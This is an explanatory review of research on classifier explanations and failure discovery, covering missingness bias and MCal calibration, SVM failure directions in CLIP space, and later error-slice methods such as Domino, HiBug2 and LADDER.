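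It must affect some of them, however. The decision layer's only input is the deep features, so if black squares change the prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle, they must have changed the features first. A feature that responds to grids or sharp edges could be badly misread, while one that responds to fur might be fairly safe. Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem, since Jain and colleagues found similar results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network Wong and colleagues used to study whether people can predict a model's behavior.

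The doubt applies mainly to the image regions that the 2021 paper displays beside its features. The workers who predicted the model's choices saw no LIME output, so the doubt does not affect that result. The researchers did use LIME for the toxicity finding, but on words rather than pixels, and they also confirmed the finding without it.

### Is the bias superficial?

Eric Wong, who co-wrote both papers, has since argued for a much cheaper remedy. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores $z$ for a masked input and replaces them with

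$$Wz+b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants, one for each class. They choose both so that the corrected scores for a masked input predict the network's answer for the complete input. This takes seconds and needs only the network's scores. If it works, they argue, the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output and not a deep flaw in what the network has learned.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without masking. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that it assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

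$$\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a network classifies half of a set of complete brain scans as "tumour" and half as "healthy", but classifies 90% of the masked scans as "healthy". The bias is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx0.37$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The bias would be zero if masking left the shares at 50/50.

The table gives the average bias on eight medical tasks. The models were a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions, and XGBoost, a program based on decision trees, for tabular data. "Built-in masking" means the model itself ignores the missing parts. For images, this is equivalent to dropping tokens.

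| Task | Unmodified | Retrained | Built-in masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
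| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on every task except brain scans, where retraining does better. However, MCal uses a separate correction for each amount of masking, while the retrained model handles all amounts. According to the paper's appendix, a single correction typically does worse than retraining.

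The results for built-in masking challenge the 2022 paper more directly, since its remedy barely helps on the medical images. Deleting words from the MedQA questions, instead of replacing them with a placeholder, also helped little, lowering the bias only from 0.161 to 0.150.

However, part of this "bias" may be correct behaviour. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, and enough such answers will shift the class shares. The measure can also miss real damage, because a network that guessed at random between the two classes for every masked scan would keep the shares at 50/50 and score zero.

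MCal's training objective has a related problem. When the mask hides the whole tumour, the target is still "tumour", because the network predicted that for the complete scan. The correction receives only the class scores, so it can't distinguish scans where the tumour is visible from scans where it is hidden. It learns to raise the probability of "tumour" for some scans that no longer show one. But an explanation method needs to detect the fall in that probability when the tumour is hidden. Retraining has the same weakness if the masked images keep their original labels.

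The objective also gives MCal an advantage on this measure. At the best value of $b$, the average corrected probability of each class on the masked training inputs equals that class's share $p_c$ among the complete inputs. The measure counts final answers rather than probabilities, so it needn't be zero, but fitting MCal comes close to optimising for a low value.

A low value doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. Suppose black squares add 2 to the "healthy" score of every masked scan. Subtracting 2 through $b$ restores the class shares but doesn't change a LIME explanation fitted to the raw scores, because LIME's regression has its own constant, which absorbs the shift. Only $W$ can change such an explanation, by mixing in the explanations for other classes.

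Sridhar and colleagues tested explanations on the brain scans. With MCal, the model lost less confidence when only the regions LIME ranked highest remained visible. But MCal trains the model to keep its answer on masked scans, so the model might lose less confidence whichever regions remained. A comparison with random rankings, like the one in the 2022 paper, would help settle this. *Improving Perturbation-Based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) offers a related correction for unreliable confidence rather than shifts between classes.

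The brain-scan task has four classes, so $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers. For ImageNet they would contain 1,001,000. Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes, and suggest using fewer parameters then. They did not test MCal on ImageNet or on a convolutional network, the type of model where the bias first showed up as predictions of mazes and crossword puzzles.

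## Can a classifier's mistakes be summed up as a direction?

Sparse decision layers and LIME both start from how a network reaches its answers. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain and colleagues look for what the images a classifier gets wrong have in common. They need only the classifier's predictions and some labelled images. They don't hide any part of an image, so missingness bias doesn't arise.

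The images have to be ones the classifier hasn't trained on, because a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training data.

### From mistakes to a direction

The method treats each class separately. For the class "old", Jain and colleagues take held-out photographs of old people and mark each one +1 if the classifier got it right and −1 if it didn't. They use CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, called its *embedding*, and then find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. If an embedding had only two numbers, this boundary would be a straight line.

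They find it with a linear *support vector machine* (SVM). For embeddings $x_i$ with marks $y_i$, the SVM chooses a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

An image adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Otherwise, its penalty grows with how far it falls short of that margin. Minimising the first term widens the gap between the boundary and the nearest images, and $C$ sets the balance between a wide gap and small penalties. Most classifiers are right far more often than wrong, so the researchers also give each mistake extra weight to keep the correct answers from dominating.

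The score of an image is

$$h(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

A negative score means that the SVM expects the classifier to get the image wrong, and the lower the score, the harder the image. The vector $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is the *failure direction*. It points towards easy images, so hard ones lie towards $-w$. (A few passages in the paper reverse the sign.)

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and let $w=(0.8,-0.6)$ and $b=0.1$. An image with embedding $(0,1)$ scores $0-0.6+0.1=-0.5$, so it counts as hard. An image with embedding $(1,0)$ scores 0.9 and counts as easy.

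An SVM returns some direction even if the mistakes have nothing in common, so the researchers judge how much to trust it by measuring the SVM's *balanced accuracy* on images held back from the fit. This is the average of the share of right answers that the SVM labels as right and the share of wrong answers that it labels as wrong. A high score means that the mistakes follow a simple pattern. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. An SVM that always predicts "right" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. One that correctly labels 72 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%.

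### Why CLIP?

CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. The two networks were trained together on captioned images so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings.

The classifier's own deep features are less suitable for the SVM, because a network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women in it, and their features may then look quite unlike those of old women it has never seen. When Jain and colleagues tried these features, the SVM's ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence, which is available without an SVM. The SVM also predicted that every training image would be classified correctly, so it could not identify the hard ones.

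Features from Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet, worked only slightly worse than CLIP's. CLIP's main advantage is therefore that it also handles text, so directions can be described in words. But because the method relies on CLIP's features, it will miss any pattern in the mistakes that those features don't represent, and a pattern it does find may not be what the classifier reacts to.

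### Putting a direction into words and pictures

To name a direction, Jain and colleagues write a list of candidate captions and let the SVM score them. For faces they combined three adjectives, three nouns and 33 phrases such as "who is wearing a hat", which makes 297 captions. They compare each caption's embedding $c$ with the embedding $r$ of a generic one, "a photo of a person", and score the normalised difference

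$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}$$

In the two-number example, let $r=(1,0)$ and $c=(0.8,0.6)$. The difference $c-r$ is $(-0.2,0.6)$, or about $(-0.32,0.95)$ after rescaling to length one. The rescaled vector scores about −0.72, so the caption describes hard images. Without the subtraction, the caption would have scored 0.38 and counted as easy, because most of its embedding reflects what it shares with the generic caption.

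For the class "old", the lowest-scoring caption was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The word "young" makes sense here because the classifier would be likely to misclassify an old woman who looks young.

The researchers put "man" and "woman" on the list themselves. The captions can only describe what someone has already thought of, whereas a person who looks through the hardest images may well notice gender without a list.

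Generating pictures avoids the list. A *diffusion model* makes an image by removing noise step by step, and some of these models take a CLIP embedding as their instruction. Jain and colleagues start from the generic caption's embedding $r$ and rotate it a little towards a unit vector $v$, which points along $-w$ for hard images or $w$ for easy ones:

$$z=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v$$

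Here $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $v$, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the rotation is nine degrees. For cats in CIFAR-10, the hard direction produced images of white cats on grass, which matched the caption that the SVM had ranked hardest. The classifier also did worse on the "hard" images than on the "easy" ones.

### Planted failures

The researchers first tested the method on failures they had created. Their training set, drawn from the celebrity photographs in CelebA, had four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely mistakes. The SVMs ranked these groups as hard more consistently than the classifier's confidence did, probably because confidence is low on every kind of difficult image, while a linear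 rule can capture only one pattern.

The SVMs were fitted on a set balanced by age and gender, which requires knowing the genders. But the method still found the pattern when that set was as skewed as the training data. It also worked on the unaltered CelebA, where women are 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the old faces the classifier gets wrong.

To repair the classifier, the researchers retrained it with double weight on every flagged training image. They compared this with an "oracle" that used the true labels to double the weight of every image of an old woman or a young man. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

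| Group | Original | Flagged images doubled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Old women | 54.2 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Young women | 91.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Old men | 90.4 | 90.1 | 87.2 |
| All | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

The method does nearly as well as the oracle, so the SVMs must have flagged mostly the right images. But the repair is weak, since even with perfect labels the gap between men and women of the same age group stays at about 30 points.

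The second planted failure was a shortage of examples. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, and the researchers removed three quarters of the examples from one subclass in each broad class, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals". Given five captions, the SVM ranked the depleted subclass as hardest in 80% of the broad classes, and first or second in 95%. Guessing would give 20% and 40%. However, the researchers had chosen to deplete the subclass that was already hardest for an earlier model, so some of these subclasses would probably have ranked first anyway.

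They then used the SVMs to pick 100 extra training images per broad class from a reserve. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for randomly chosen images and 71.6% for images the classifier was least confident about. Accuracy on the depleted subclasses also rose more than with either alternative.

### Failures nobody planted

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on most of it is right about 93% of the time, which leaves few mistakes to study, so Jain and colleagues trained a weaker one on a fifth of the data. They found that white cats on grass and black dogs were hard to classify, while brown cats were easy.

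CIFAR-10 has no labels for white cats on grass, so the researchers checked the result on the test images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to each caption. Accuracy was lower near the hard captions than near the easy ones. This check is partly circular, since the researchers used CLIP both to suggest the group and to choose which images belonged to it. The mistakes are real, because they were measured against the labels of new test images. It is still uncertain whether the caption describes the group correctly and how badly the classifier does on the true group.

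CLIP can sort many images into such a group wrongly. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) found this with a different classifier on CelebA, in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. The classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the photographs of women in hats, but the measured failure rate was only 38% when they used CLIP to select those photographs. CLIP put 7,393 faces in the group, while CelebA's labels give 2,947, so at least 60% of the faces CLIP selected didn't belong there. The accuracy figures for white cats on grass may likewise understate the problem.

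Jain and colleagues also tried to repair the CIFAR-10 classifier with synthetic data. They gave the hard captions to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated 100 pictures per class and retrained the classifier's last layer with them. This improved accuracy on the hard groups more than using pictures from generic captions did, but it lowered overall accuracy from 79.1% to 77.8%. Pictures from generic captions lowered it to 78.4%, so about half of the loss comes from adding any synthetic pictures. Whether the improvement is worth the loss depends on how much the hard group matters, and it probably isn't worth it for a group like white cats on grass.

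On ImageNet, the directions corresponded to the colour of a red wolf's coat and to whether a person was holding the tench in a photograph. Captions found with a ResNet-18 also identified easy and hard groups of images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, almost as well as captions found with those networks. The failures therefore seem to come largely from the dataset and the task, and much less from the particular network.

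The most practically important example is a classifier for chest X-rays. Jain and colleagues looked at X-rays of patients without an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In 38% of these images, the beam had passed from front to back (AP). Most chest X-rays are taken from back to front, which gives a clearer picture but requires a patient who can stand. AP images made up 55% of the classifier's mistakes and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. Since the classifier was wrong on 12.6% of all the effusion-free images, its error rate must have been about 18% on AP images and 9% on the others.

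A classifier that used position as a sign of illness would behave this way, because patients too ill to stand get AP images. AP images with fluid would also be easy for it to classify, which matches the SVM's result for that class. But the flagged images were also blurrier and darker, and AP images often have "portable" or "AP" printed on them, so the classifier may be reacting to any of these. The pattern was different for lung masses, where AP images were hard when the patient did have a mass.

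The SVM flagged 28% of the class, more than twice the share the classifier got wrong, so most flagged images were classified correctly. A failure direction describes a group with a higher risk of error, but it is a poor guide to whether any one image was misclassified.

### More than one failure per class

A single direction can't describe every pattern of mistakes. Suppose a cat classifier fails on very dark and very bright photographs, and brightness corresponds to one line through the embedding space. Along that line $h(x)$ can only rise or only fall, so it can't be low at both ends and high in the middle. The SVM will flag the dark photographs or the bright ones, or find no pattern. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only the most prominent failure of a class and leave separating multiple failures to later work.

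Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published earlier in 2022, can separate them. It also uses CLIP, but it groups images that look alike and share the same kind of error, then picks the caption closest to the centre of each group. A language model, rather than a person, writes the candidate captions.

On the skewed CelebA data, Domino also found the gender problem, though Jain and colleagues report that it did so less consistently than the SVMs. Domino's captions were less useful. One cluster got "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner", which lie near the centre of a group of women's faces but wouldn't help a developer decide what data to collect. Captioning was easier for the SVM because its list contained only sensible descriptions of faces. The comparison also limited Domino to two clusters, so it provides little evidence about classes with many kinds of failure.

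### How the method has fared since

Gannamaneni and colleagues, most of whom work at the Fraunhofer Institute IAIS in Germany, ran the later test that bears most directly on failure directions, a method they call SVM-FD. Their classifier, a vision transformer, had to recognise that CelebA's 202,599 photographs show people, and it was right 94.4% of the time. It often labelled people in hats as "artifact", apparently because it took the hat to be the main object. The researchers used CelebA's labels to search all pairs of attributes for the groups it classified worst, and women in hats were at the top of that list.

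SVM-FD returned one group of 2,642 faces, on which the classifier was wrong 43% of the time, with the caption "a photo of a person wearing a hat". The caption mentions hats but not women, although the classifier did worst on women in hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues measured the group's overlap with each of the five worst groups by dividing the number of faces in both by the number in at least one, and got 0.11 to 0.16. The overlap with women in hats was 0.11, or only about 550 shared faces. Domino returned a larger group of 11,726 faces and had overlaps of 0.13 to 0.24, but its captions included "a photo of the vocalist person".

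The paper reports that SVM-FD's group contains 24% of all the classifier's misses, which doesn't match its other figures. 43% of 2,642 is about 1,135, only a tenth of the roughly 11,260 misses in the whole dataset. The 24% would make sense if the researchers had used about half of the faces to fit the SVM and scored it on the rest, but then the overlaps may also be too low. The measure also favours the researchers' own method, which searches the same list of attributes that defines the worst groups. They concede that methods without such a list could find weaknesses nobody had listed, provided people can understand the descriptions.

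Other recent papers criticise the approach without testing it. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, argue that CLIP's space mixes many attributes together, so groups found there are often incoherent. They instead start by having GPT propose attributes, such as an object's colour or the clutter behind it, and tag every image. A program then searches for combinations of tags with low accuracy. Each group has a clear description, but there are a great many overlapping groups, and they aren't separate faults. When the researchers retrained a network on white, sitting teddy bears, it also improved on groups that shared one of those tags and got slightly worse on groups that shared neither.

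Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, keep the embeddings but drop the straight boundary. They link each image to its nearest neighbours and search for a set of images with high error and many links within it, so the set can have any shape. To find a second failure, they remove the first set and search again. The method also works on text, and in a toxicity classifier it found toxic comments that the model had missed, most of which spoke well of minority groups. They also added real photographs of blond men to the training data of a classifier that did badly on them. This raised the accuracy of its weakest group far more than adding the same number of random photographs did. The result suggests that the small gains in the 2022 paper are due at least partly to the repairs it tried, and that a good description of a failure can be more useful than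 those gains imply.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection, that explanations drawn from an outside model such as CLIP have no connection to how the classifier reaches its decisions and may carry over the outside model's biases. The paper instead uses concept bottleneck models and groups their errors by the concepts that the model got wrong. The objection is sound for causes, since an SVM that separates mistakes by gender doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender. But the classifier has low accuracy on old women whatever the cause, and that is often reason enough to collect more photographs of them. CB-SLICE also requires a network built around concepts, while a failure direction needs only predictions.

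Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a simpler kind of direction that deals with part of this objection and with the hand-written captions. They learn a mapping from the classifier's own features into a space shared by images and text, such as CLIP's. There they take the average of the correctly classified images of a class and subtract the average of the misclassified ones:

$$\Delta=\bar x_{\text{correct}}-\bar x_{\text{wrong}}$$

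They retrieve the sentences closest to $\Delta$ from a large collection of captions or radiology reports, and ask a language model which attributes the classifier might depend on. They then test each suggestion by checking whether accuracy drops on images without the attribute. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier had learned to rely on the tubes, and did worse on patients who hadn't yet received them. The method doesn't need a list of attributes written in advance, but it could find chest tubes only because radiologists had mentioned them in their reports.
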